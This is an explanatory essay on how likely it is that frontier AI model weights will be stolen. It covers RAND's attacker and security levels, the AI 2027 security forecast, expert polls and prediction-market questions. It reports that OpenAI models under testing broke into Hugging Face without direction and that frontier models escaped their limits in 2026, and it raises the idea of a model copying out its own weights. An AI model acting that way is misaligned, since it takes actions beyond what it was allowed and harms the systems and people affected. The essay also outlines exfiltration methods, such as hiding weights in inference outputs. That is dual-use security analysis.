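# How likely is it that frontier AI model weights will be stolen?

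## What a theft estimate has to specify

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine what it outputs. During training, a program adjusts these numbers as it processes huge quantities of text and other data, and the results are saved as a set of files. Some developers put those files online for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the research, calls such models "open-weight". Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the files of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable of their time.

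Experts and forecasting platforms have estimated the probability that someone will steal frontier AI model weights. Two of these estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other, because "the weights get stolen" can mean several events with different probabilities.

### Why a copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because nearly all the expensive work of building a model goes into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and, according to the report, needs only two other things to use the model. The first is computing power, which the report priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The second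 is the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because more employees need to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the stolen files anyway.

Frontier model weights already ran to terabytes in 2024. RAND considers this an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of that size is easier to spot or block. Size is less of an obstacle to someone with physical access to the machines, because a few terabytes fit on an ordinary portable drive.

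A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. When someone abuses a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can close the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but none of these steps affects files on someone else's machines. The model's safety training gives little protection either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Researchers have also stripped such protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but that costs far more, and the developer can still shut the service down.

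Copying also leaves the original files in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself or learn of it later from another source.

### Four events that people call theft

Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's control without permission. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies one way this could happen. An attacker takes over a server that answers users' questions and hides small pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. An accomplice outside collects the answers and reassembles the pieces.

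In a leak, someone with lawful access to the weights makes them public, or lets them become public, without permission. The usual example is the Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, so nobody had to break into Meta to get it.

Unauthorised access means using a model without permission but without obtaining its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They got in on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems. The model still ran on machines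 the group did not control, so Anthropic could lock them out.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, which copies some of the other model's abilities but not its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

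Any forecast depends on how these events are distinguished, and researchers do not always distinguish them in the same way. Nevo and colleagues define their subject as "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and include distillation in their list of 38 attack routes. A forecaster who used that list as a definition could conclude, based on the US agencies' account, that the event has already happened several times. A question about exfiltration therefore has to exclude distillation explicitly.

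A theft estimate should also exclude the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) treats these as a separate asset with its own defences. Someone can pick up an insight from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen but can't take a terabyte of weights that way, so "China steals AI secrets" is much easier to bring about than "China steals the weights".

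### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The likelihood of theft depends heavily on who attempts it. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and match each with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system would need to resist it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
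|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most of these efforts |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and much more access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
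| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most of these operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

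The classes describe operations rather than organisations. Indiscriminate attacks by a strong criminal group belong in OC2, but a months-long operation by the same group against one target belongs in OC3. A major intelligence agency works mostly at OC4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether China could steal the weights is therefore a separate question from whether it would use one of its few OC5 operations to do so.

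The table groups insiders with criminal syndicates, although a disgruntled researcher has far less than a syndicate's million dollars. RAND put the two together only because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The wording in the last column also gets weaker toward the bottom. SL1 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to stop most of its attackers' operations. Even a developer at SL5 would therefore have some chance of losing its weights. RAND also rated how feasible each attack route is for each class of attacker, but those ratings are for a single operation against an average technology company, so they aren't forecasts of theft from a frontier developer.

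The headcounts may become outdated sooner than the rest of the definitions. The definitions cover any operation "comparable to" one with a given number of people and amount of money, so they can include attackers who replace staff with software. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the AI repository Hugging Face using a previously unknown exploit. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no employee had directed them to. An attacker with such models might operate about one class above what its headcount suggests.

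### What the question has to fix

A usable estimate specifies which developers, model, and attacker it covers, its end date, and whether it gives the probability that a theft occurs or that one is publicly confirmed.

A theft estimate has to specify which developers it covers, because that choice can change the probability several-fold. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance of losing its weights in some period. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 23%. If the companies would all lose their weights together, for example because they depend on the same flawed software, it could be as low as 5%. Someone who says "5% for Anthropic" may well agree with someone who says "23% for the industry".

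Which models count as "frontier" also changes over time. A company's best model in January may be its third best by December, and by then its files may be on more machines with weaker security. Older models are also worth less. Perrigo reports a common view that open models trail the closed frontier by three to six months, so a thief who steals a year-old model may gain little beyond what anyone can download for free. An estimate should count a theft only if the model was among the most capable when the copying finished and the copy was complete enough to run.

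An estimate should specify the attacker, because theft by anyone is more likely than theft by a state, and theft by a state is more likely than theft by China. It should also specify whether two unusual cases count as theft. A government might compel a company on its own soil to hand over the weights, which looks more like seizure than exfiltration. A model might also copy out its own weights without a human thief, which no longer seems too far-fetched to include after July 2026.

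A theft can take a long time, so an estimate has to specify which date counts. The sensible choice is the date on which the copy becomes complete. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks too fast for any human response, leaks over days or weeks, and leaks over months or years. In their worked example, a one-terabyte model sits behind servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An attacker hiding the weights in that traffic needs about a day, or more than 200 days with their detection method in place. A slow theft that starts in mid-2027 could therefore finish in 2028, when the model may be obsolete.

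### Theft and disclosure

The last item on the list is the easiest to overlook. Here are two invented questions that differ in nothing else:

1. Before 1 January 2031, will anyone copy the complete weights of a frontier model out of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI without permission?
2. Before 1 January 2031, will the company concerned or the US government publicly confirm that somebody has done so?

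Take a forecaster who puts the theft at 40% and thinks that a theft, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming to light and being public by the deadline. The answer to the second question is then 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. In general:

P(confirmed by the date) = P(theft by the date) × P(confirmed by the date, given a theft)

The probability of a publicly disclosed theft is the probability of theft multiplied by the probability that a theft is disclosed. Inferring the first factor from a published estimate of the product is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disclosure. A 10% estimate for disclosed theft implies a 20% chance of theft if the chance of disclosure is one in two, but 80% if it is one in eight. Leaving aside false confirmations, an estimate for disclosed theft gives only a minimum for the probability of theft.

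The second factor seems to be well below one, at least for states. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Discovery can be slow even when no spy agency is hiding the attack. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days that the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face.

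Forecasting platforms nonetheless have good reason to ask the second kind of question, because someone has to be able to determine the answer. People worried about what a thief would do with the model care about the first kind.

### From a yearly chance to a longer one

Some estimates come as a chance per year and others as a chance by a date. Converting between them takes one formula. Let h be the chance of a theft in a given year, provided none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is 1 − h, and through t years in a row it is (1 − h)^t. So the chance of at least one theft in t years is

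1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of theft is 10% a year, the chance over four years is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Adding the yearly chances would give 40%, which double-counts futures with thefts in more than one year. By the same formula, a forecast of 50% within four years corresponds to about 16% a year.

The same calculation applies to repeated attempts. If each operation has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent operations have a 63% chance of at least one success.

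All this assumes that h stays the same, which may be wrong in at least two ways. The first is that conditions change. Models become more valuable, attackers get better tools, and developers improve their defences, though RAND thought in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years to build. When h changes, the chance of theft over the whole period is one minus the product of each year's chance of no theft. If the yearly chance of theft is 5%, 10%, 20% and then 30%, the four-year total is 52%, whereas holding it at the first year's 5% would give 19%.

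The other trouble is not knowing h in the first place. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities: defences are good and h is 1%, or they are poor and h is 19%. The average is 10%, but the chance over four years comes to 30%, not 34%, and over ten years to 49% instead of 65%. The gap opens because the years are not separate draws. If defences are good they are good every year, and each year without a theft makes that possibility more likely. (The forecaster does have to be able to tell that the year went by without one.)

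A theft may also have happened already, unnoticed. If a question covers both past and future thefts, and the chance is 10% for the past and 10% for each of the next four years, the chance of at least one theft is 41%.

The formula works poorly for public disclosure, even if every theft eventually becomes public. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10% and each theft becomes public exactly two years later. After four years, the chance that a theft has occurred is 34%, but the chance that one has been publicly confirmed is only 19%, because only thefts from the first two years would be public by then.

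## The case that a state will probably steal frontier weights

Most people who expect frontier weights to be stolen expect a state to steal them. They argue that the leading intelligence agencies already break into well-defended organisations, that AI companies are easier targets than many of these, and that the weights are worth the effort.

Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) gives the fullest public version of this argument. It supplements AI 2027, a detailed story about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, published by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the story, China steals the best American model in early 2027. The supplement sets out the reasoning behind the theft, and its appendix reports two polls of security professionals.

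### The two polls

On 16 November 2024, 30 people at an AI security workshop at FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, were polled on the claim that before 2030 some state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American developer. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral, two disagreed and three did not answer. Dean calls this "strong consensus", which fairly describes the views of this group.

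The 21 who agreed make up 78% of the answers, but they weren't asked for a probability, so this doesn't mean the group put the chance of theft at 78%. Someone would agree with the statement whether they thought the chance was 55% or 95%. Suppose the two who disagreed would have said 20% and the four neutrals 50%. The poll is then consistent with a group average of 52%, if everyone who agreed would have said 55%, or 79%, if they would all have said 90%. It does show that most of these people thought a theft more likely than not by 2030, which works out at a chance of roughly 13% a year or more over the five years.

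The statement is also broad. It covers theft by any state from any US company, even if nobody ever discovers it.

Most of the same 27 people thought that the best protection, SL5, was a long way off. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without both legal pressure and help from the US government, while five disagreed. Only six thought that the government could bring a whole frontier development effort to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Fifteen thought it couldn't.

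In January 2025 a second group, of ten people, met on Zoom and did give percentages. They put the chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%. They also estimated that if a state stole frontier weights from the US in 2027, the US government would have a 46.9% chance of finding out in under a month. Ten people are too few to justify the decimal places. Dean reports no question to this group about how likely the theft itself was, so neither poll gives a probability of theft.

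### Dean's test for each security level

Dean keeps RAND's five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5) and defines the matching security levels more precisely. A company is at weights security level 3 (WSL3) if it has a 95% chance of defeating an OC3 operation that tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months. Each other level uses the same test against the attacker class with the same number. Algorithmic secrets have a separate scale, because a spy can do serious damage by stealing about a kilobyte of text.

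Because of the two-month limit, security depends partly on bandwidth. To steal a ten-terabyte file in time, a thief has to move five terabytes a month, and somebody may notice. Dean expects the leading model's files to grow from about one terabyte in December 2024 to ten in April 2027, then shrink as AI-run research makes models more efficient. Dean's figures don't always match the two-month limit. For December 2025, Dean pairs a four-terabyte model with a required rate of one terabyte a month, at which the theft would take four months.

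Falling short of WSL4 doesn't by itself mean that a theft is likely, because a company falls short whether an OC4 operation would succeed 6% of the time or 90% of the time. For a theft to be likely, the chance of success has to be well above 5%, or the state has to keep trying. At 5% per attempt, it takes 14 independent attempts before a theft becomes more likely than not.

### From startup security to a theft in 2027

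Dean estimated that in December 2024, startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at WSL2 and Google might have been at WSL3. The main reason was the threat from insiders, who count as OC3 attackers. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading startup could interact with the weights in their daily research, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% chance of stopping any one of them. Dean presents this as an outsider's estimate, writing that key protections "probably" relied on methods such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while a chip processes it.

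The forecast then runs to the end of 2027. "OpenBrain" and "DeepCent" are Dean's invented names for the leading American and Chinese companies.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's weights security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent's weights security level | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
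| Of these, compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean expected little improvement in 2025, because companies gained more from giving researchers easy access to the weights than from securing them. In his forecast, models become good enough at speeding up AI research in 2026 that a lead of a few months starts to matter, so OpenBrain raises its security to WSL3. That would stop most criminals and insiders, but not the standard operations of a leading intelligence agency. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-2. The US government finds out within a month and steps in, and OpenBrain reaches WSL5 by the end of the year.

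In the forecast, the theft happens after the models have become worth stealing and before the defences have caught up. This timing is the most persuasive part of the forecast because it doesn't depend on companies being careless. The models only have to gain value faster than companies' commercial interests lead them to improve security.

On these assumptions, there may even be more than one theft. The main obstacle Dean describes for a thief is a restriction on high-bandwidth connections out of the data centre, which works best when the model is enormous. If developers get more of their progress from further training of the same underlying model, a thief who already has that model may need only the changes, which could fit in a much smaller file.

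### The assumed spies

The last row of the table comes from assuming that 0.5% of the people with privileged access at the American company are passing information to China, rising to 1% in 2026. Dean says that roughly 0.5% of the Manhattan Project's thousand most important employees were spies.

The January 2025 group reached a similar answer using a different method. They estimated a 51% chance that a hypothetical US government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen partly to keep spies out, would include at least one who was a foreign spy or under coercion. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, that comes to about 0.36% per person. Their estimate for a Chinese project of the same size was 31.7%, or about 0.19% per person.

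If each of a thousand people with privileged access had a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all of them were loyal would be below 1%. But Dean defines privileged access as access to algorithmic secrets, and a researcher who knows the company's best training methods may have no way of copying several terabytes of weights out of a data centre. The theft of secrets looks close to inevitable in Dean's forecast, while the same spies would help a weight thief less directly, for example by revealing where the files are and who can reach them.

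### What is story and what is forecast

The WSL2 rating described conditions in late 2024. Dean's figures for security levels, staff and model sizes are forecasts, with dates and arguments, but Dean defends them only for the "racing" version of AI 2027, in which the US and China hurry to get ahead of each other.

The theft is harder to classify, because Dean writes "We model China succeeding" without giving a probability. A scenario writer has to decide whether the theft happens, and would include it whether they thought it 55% or 95% likely. Quoting AI 2027 as a prediction that China will steal the weights in 2027 therefore implies more confidence than its authors expressed. Dean also adjusted some poll answers to fit the scenario. The ten participants thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would need more than a month to discover a theft, and Dean raised their figure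 a little because officials in the scenario are paying closer attention.

### How the forecast has held up

The modelled theft is set in early 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. It didn't grade the security levels. If the theft were delayed in proportion to the slower measured progress, the roughly 22 months between the scenario's publication and early 2027 would become about 34, which would put the theft in early 2028, still well before 2030.

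They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most. This probably makes theft easier than the scenario suggests, because when several companies have models of nearly the same quality, a state can target the company with the weakest security.

AI hacking has moved in the direction Dean expected. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found most capability predictions running late but described those on safety, security and governance as "a different story". Its main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe several incidents from July and August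 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, in which frontier models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. In their view, these incidents showed that AI could carry out a hack from start to finish. That helps an attacking state, though defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Dean's prediction that China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026 looks weaker. In September, US agencies were still accusing six separate Chinese companies of distilling American models. Beijing may be coordinating them secretly, but there is no public sign of the state-run project that carries out the theft in AI 2027.

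### Ladish and Nevo

The boldest claim by a named expert predates Dean's forecast and comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research. In a February 2024 talk, published in writing as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish gave an "informed guess" that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish said that states would be able to steal model weights and crucial intellectual property unless something changed, and added, "In fact, I expect it has already happened."

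"It" in that sentence could mean the theft of weights, of other intellectual property, or of both, and those have very different probabilities. Ladish gave no evidence of a particular theft and said the talk reflected an outsider's understanding of Anthropic. But if the sentence is about weights, it implies a better than even chance that a state had them by early 2024, which is a stronger claim than any in Dean's forecast.

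Ladish expected the problem to last because of the cost of security. Companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he admitted the estimate wasn't well calibrated. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't. Ladish still called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, and described how Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people.

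Suppose a company reached SL5, and a top-priority state operation would then fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. The state would still have a 10 to 20% chance of stealing the weights in each two-year period, or 27 to 49% over six years. A company probably couldn't reach SL5 while selling access to the model, because serving customers requires machines that read the weights constantly, and the strictest protections would cut those machines off from almost everything else.

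Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, argued in an interview that employees might leak the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Somebody might bribe or blackmail an employee, or win them over to a cause. Nevo doubted that the head of any AI company could name 50 employees with at least 98% confidence that each wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 people who each had a 98% chance of not leaking the weights, the chance that none of them would is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

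The arithmetic is right, but the 98% is illustrative. Nobody measured it, and Nevo didn't say what period it covers. If the remaining 2% applied to Dean's thousand employees, about 20 people at a single company would be thieves. With Dean's 0.5%, a group of 50 would have a 22% chance of including somebody compromised, so the answer depends almost entirely on a number that no one knows. Nevo's figure is better for showing how little a chief executive can know about 50 people than for estimating how often employees steal. It is still a strong reason to let fewer people copy the weights, because with ten people at 98% each, the chance of a leak falls to 18%.

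### What the 2026 surveys asked

The most obvious place to look for a newer estimate is a survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Between April and July 2026, 111 national security practitioners completed it, 87% of whom had served in the US government. They answered more than 70 questions, several of which asked for probabilities. For instance, their median estimate of the probability that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%.

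None of the survey's 58 findings gives a probability of weight theft. Only the written answers mention it, with some respondents warning that poor cybersecurity would make it easier to steal model weights and weapons designs. The survey offers some indirect support for the pessimists. Among the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term. But 81% also expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defence listed, and neither finding is specific to AI companies.

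The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about related risks in May and June 2026. The highlights in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cover cybercrime losses, AI disasters and government restrictions on new models, but not stolen weights. The November 2024 poll, though two years old, is therefore still the most direct evidence of what a group of security professionals thinks.

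### The premises behind the argument

Put together, the case needs a capable attacker, a target worth attacking, defences below the attacker's level and enough attempts for one to succeed.

The best evidence for this case concerns the attackers' ability. Ladish points to the F-35 fighter, whose plans China stole through less secure contractors, even though the US government had strong reason to protect the aircraft's more than $50 billion of intellectual property. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds attack, which experts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers put a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo told Rodriguez that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. These are famous successes, and nobody publishes a matching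 list of failures, so they show that states can carry out such attacks but not how often they succeed. Ladish's summary was that advanced states "can compromise almost any target, but it's pretty expensive to do so".

The value of the weights can be partly measured, because a thief roughly saves the cost of training them. How much a state wants them has to be inferred. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum from April 2026 which found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The campaigns show that these entities are persistent and want American AI. They may also show that Chinese companies have found a cheaper way to get much of what they want.

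The claim that the defences are weak rests on expert judgement. Ladish and Dean both placed leading startups at around level 2 or 3 in 2024, but neither rating came from a test attack on the companies. The ratings also don't reflect anything the companies have done since.

The number of attempts is an assumption. RAND estimated how many operations the top cyber powers can run in a year, but Dean, Ladish and Nevo don't count how many have targeted AI weights. The probability of theft depends on both this number and each attempt's chance of success. In an invented example, there is a 70% chance that some state makes ten serious attempts before 2030, and otherwise no state tries. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the probability of theft is 46%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 13%. Someone who thinks the companies are well below WSL4 will choose a chance per attempt of around 10% or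 higher. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the probability of theft too high if a defence that stops one attempt will usually stop the next.

Pessimists can fairly reply that ten attempts is a low guess, because several companies build frontier models, each releases new ones every few months, and a state can try many ways to break into each company.

### Do these experts count as independent witnesses?

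This evidence comes largely from a small group of people who know each other, and a sceptic might add that they would benefit if governments and companies spent more on AI security. Both polls took place at FAR.Labs events. Dean based the forecast on RAND's levels and those polls. Ladish said at an effective altruism conference that conversations with two of the RAND authors, including Nevo, had influenced the talk a lot. People who think theft is a serious danger are also more likely to attend a Saturday workshop about it. The 21 votes, the talk and the forecast are therefore closer to one well-informed opinion that many people share than to 23 separate opinions.

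A weaker objection is that security researchers gain financially from alarm. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and the people who know most about a company's defences usually work there. The RAND team also drew on a wider group, interviewing about 30 experts from AI companies, cybersecurity companies and national security. The SolarWinds and F-35 breaches are also evidence that doesn't depend on what any of these people stand to gain.

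A better test would put the same question to good forecasters who don't work in AI security. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for a different risk, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster (chosen for an accurate record on past questions) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. This is little direct evidence about weight theft, but the superforecasters' higher estimate counts against assuming that AI experts' estimates must be too high because they are AI experts.

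## The case for lower odds, and what forecasting platforms say

Two websites, Manifold and Metaculus, let people outside AI security forecast whether someone will steal model weights. On Manifold, a prediction market site, traders use play money called mana (Ṁ) to buy YES or NO shares in a question. Each winning share pays one mana, so the price of a YES share serves as the market's probability. Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities directly instead of betting, and the site combines them into one figure and later scores each person's accuracy.

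The open forecasting question with the most traders, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce …*, stood at 41% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights …* covers only thieves from Russia. On Metaculus, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" …* is about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Metaculus also has *Will the model weights of any AI system …*, which covers leaks as well as thefts, and *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI …*, which is about how much computation, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), went into training a stolen model. Some older questions about particular models have closed, including Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) and two Manifold questions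 about GPT-4 listed in Accrue's *Markets by Saint Germain*.

| Source | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability and date read | People | Who has to make it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes thieves took the weights of a proprietary model | Before 2027 | 41% (9 May 2026) | 36 | The company |
| Metaculus | Confirmation that the agents in the July 2026 incident exfiltrated any OpenAI weights | Before 2027 | 7% (9 September 2026) | 14 | Title requires confirmation but names no source |
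| Manifold | Public attribution to a Russian actor of a weight theft from a large frontier developer | Before 2030 | 50% (16 December 2025) | 3 | A government, the victim, a security firm or a major news outlet |
| Metaculus | Someone steals or leaks the weights of any AI system developed by a frontier lab | Before 2030 | No aggregate shown (28 December 2024) | 6 | Nobody, going by the title |
| Metaculus | The training compute of an exfiltrated AI exceeds a threshold | Five dates, 2026 to 2040 | No forecast shown (around January 2025) | Not shown | Nobody, going by the title |
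| Metaculus | The weights of Meta's OPT-175B become public through a leak or hack | Before 2023 | 1%, resolved No | 57 | Public by definition |
| Accrue | GPT-4's weights have already leaked on the deep or dark web | None in the title | 9%, listed as resolved | 35 | Nobody, going by the title |
| Accrue | China has or had access to GPT-4's weights, with proof | Before 2025 | 5%, listed as resolved | 15 | Title requires proof but names no source |

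These prices give sceptics limited support. The two Manifold figures for open questions are close to 50%, and the 7% concerns a single incident. The low figures for GPT-4 and OPT-175B each concern one model over a short period. But the sceptics' arguments are stronger than these prices suggest, and some appear in the comments under the 41% question.

### What counts as a yes

The 41% question requires the company itself to acknowledge the theft. If the FBI reported a theft from OpenAI and OpenAI never acknowledged it, the answer would be no. Only four companies count, and xAI is not one of them. A theft by an employee who carried the files out on a drive might not count either, because the company has to report a cyberattack. On the other hand, the theft of any proprietary model would count, even a small or obsolete one that is not a frontier model.

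Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access in the Mythos incident of April 2026 but said that nobody had stolen the weights. For that reason, a comment from one automated trader called the incident "a clean miss" rather than a weight theft.

The Russian question has much stricter criteria. The model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and its developer must have annual revenue above $500 million. The thieves must obtain either the complete model or a version saved at least 70% of the way through training. They must also have a Russian connection and a reputation for sophisticated attacks. Finally, a government or a major security firm must name Russia, since "Eastern European threat actors" is too vague to count, and a security firm's report also needs support from a leading news outlet.

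A real Russian theft could easily fail this test. Investigators might blame the wrong country, or take until 2031 to blame the right one. A developer might also train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and stealing that model wouldn't qualify.

By contrast, "stolen or leaked" is very broad. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had permanently leaked. The Metaculus question covers any system from a frontier lab, so it could resolve as "yes" if an employee posted an old speech model online. The word "leaked" is also used loosely. The headline of Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) describes unauthorised access as a leak, although the group never had the weights.

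Answers to the question about training compute could show whether people expect thieves to keep up with the frontier. Its thresholds are 10e26 for 2026, 10e28 for 2028, 10e30 for 2032 and 10e32 for both 2036 and 2040. Forecasters would need to know whether 10e26 means 10^27, as it does in standard notation, or 10^26, which people often mean when they write it.

### The argument for low odds

A thief has to succeed at every stage, so theft can be unlikely even when no single stage has especially low odds. In an invented example, there is a 70% chance that a state makes a determined effort before the deadline. If it tries, it has a 60% chance of getting into the company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the weights, then a 50% chance of copying them out before anyone stops it. Multiplied together, these give a theft probability of about 11%. If the company then has a 25% chance of discovering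 and announcing the theft in time, the probability of an announcement falls below 3%.

The weakness of this argument is that a skilled attacker is likely to do well at every stage and can try again after a failure. Raising the last three chances to 80% each brings the theft probability to 36%. Besides listing many stages, the sceptic therefore needs evidence that the later ones remain difficult for someone who has passed the earlier ones.

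A second automated trader on Manifold put the chance of a company announcement at about 25%, citing a "triple hurdle". A cyberattack has to steal proprietary weights, the thieves have to take the weights specifically, and the company has to announce it. But the first hurdle already includes the second, so there are only two, a theft and an announcement. For example, multiplying a 50% chance for each of the three hurdles gives 12.5%, but counting the theft only once gives the correct figure of 25%.

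The sceptics' more concrete argument is that the files are large, which makes a transfer easier to spot. Yet the ten-terabyte model that Dean expected by April 2027 could be copied over two months at about 15 megabits a second, a rate an ordinary home broadband connection can handle. File size therefore protects the weights only if the company limits outgoing traffic tightly or inspects it closely enough to notice a slow leak.

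Security is also improving. The two automated traders cited the companies' investment in it, voluntary agreements with the US government in May 2026 and European enforcement due to begin that August. If defences improve faster than attackers do, past breaches elsewhere will overstate the danger. But in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that frontier labs weren't protected against states that made them a priority target. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* (2026) also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared a security flaw that may have helped Chinese companies distil their models, though it didn't expose any weights.

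Better security may reduce the number of thefts, but companies will know about a larger share of them, because monitoring that stops some thieves will detect others only after they have copied the files. A sceptic therefore can't assume that every improvement in security lowers the chance of an announcement as much as it lowers the chance of a theft.

The sceptics' most persuasive point about announcements is that both the company and the thief have reason to keep a theft quiet. A company that admits losing its weights may frighten customers and investors and invite government intervention. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, points out that a developer could recognise its own model if a thief published it or sold access to it, perhaps through a secret trigger trained into the model in advance. Publishing would also harm a state's diplomatic relations, and might prompt companies to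 tighten security before the state could steal again.

Companies sometimes report embarrassing incidents, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face was the victim and could have disclosed the break-in itself. If someone quietly copies OpenAI's weights, OpenAI may be the only organisation besides the thief's that ever finds out.

### How far to trust the prices

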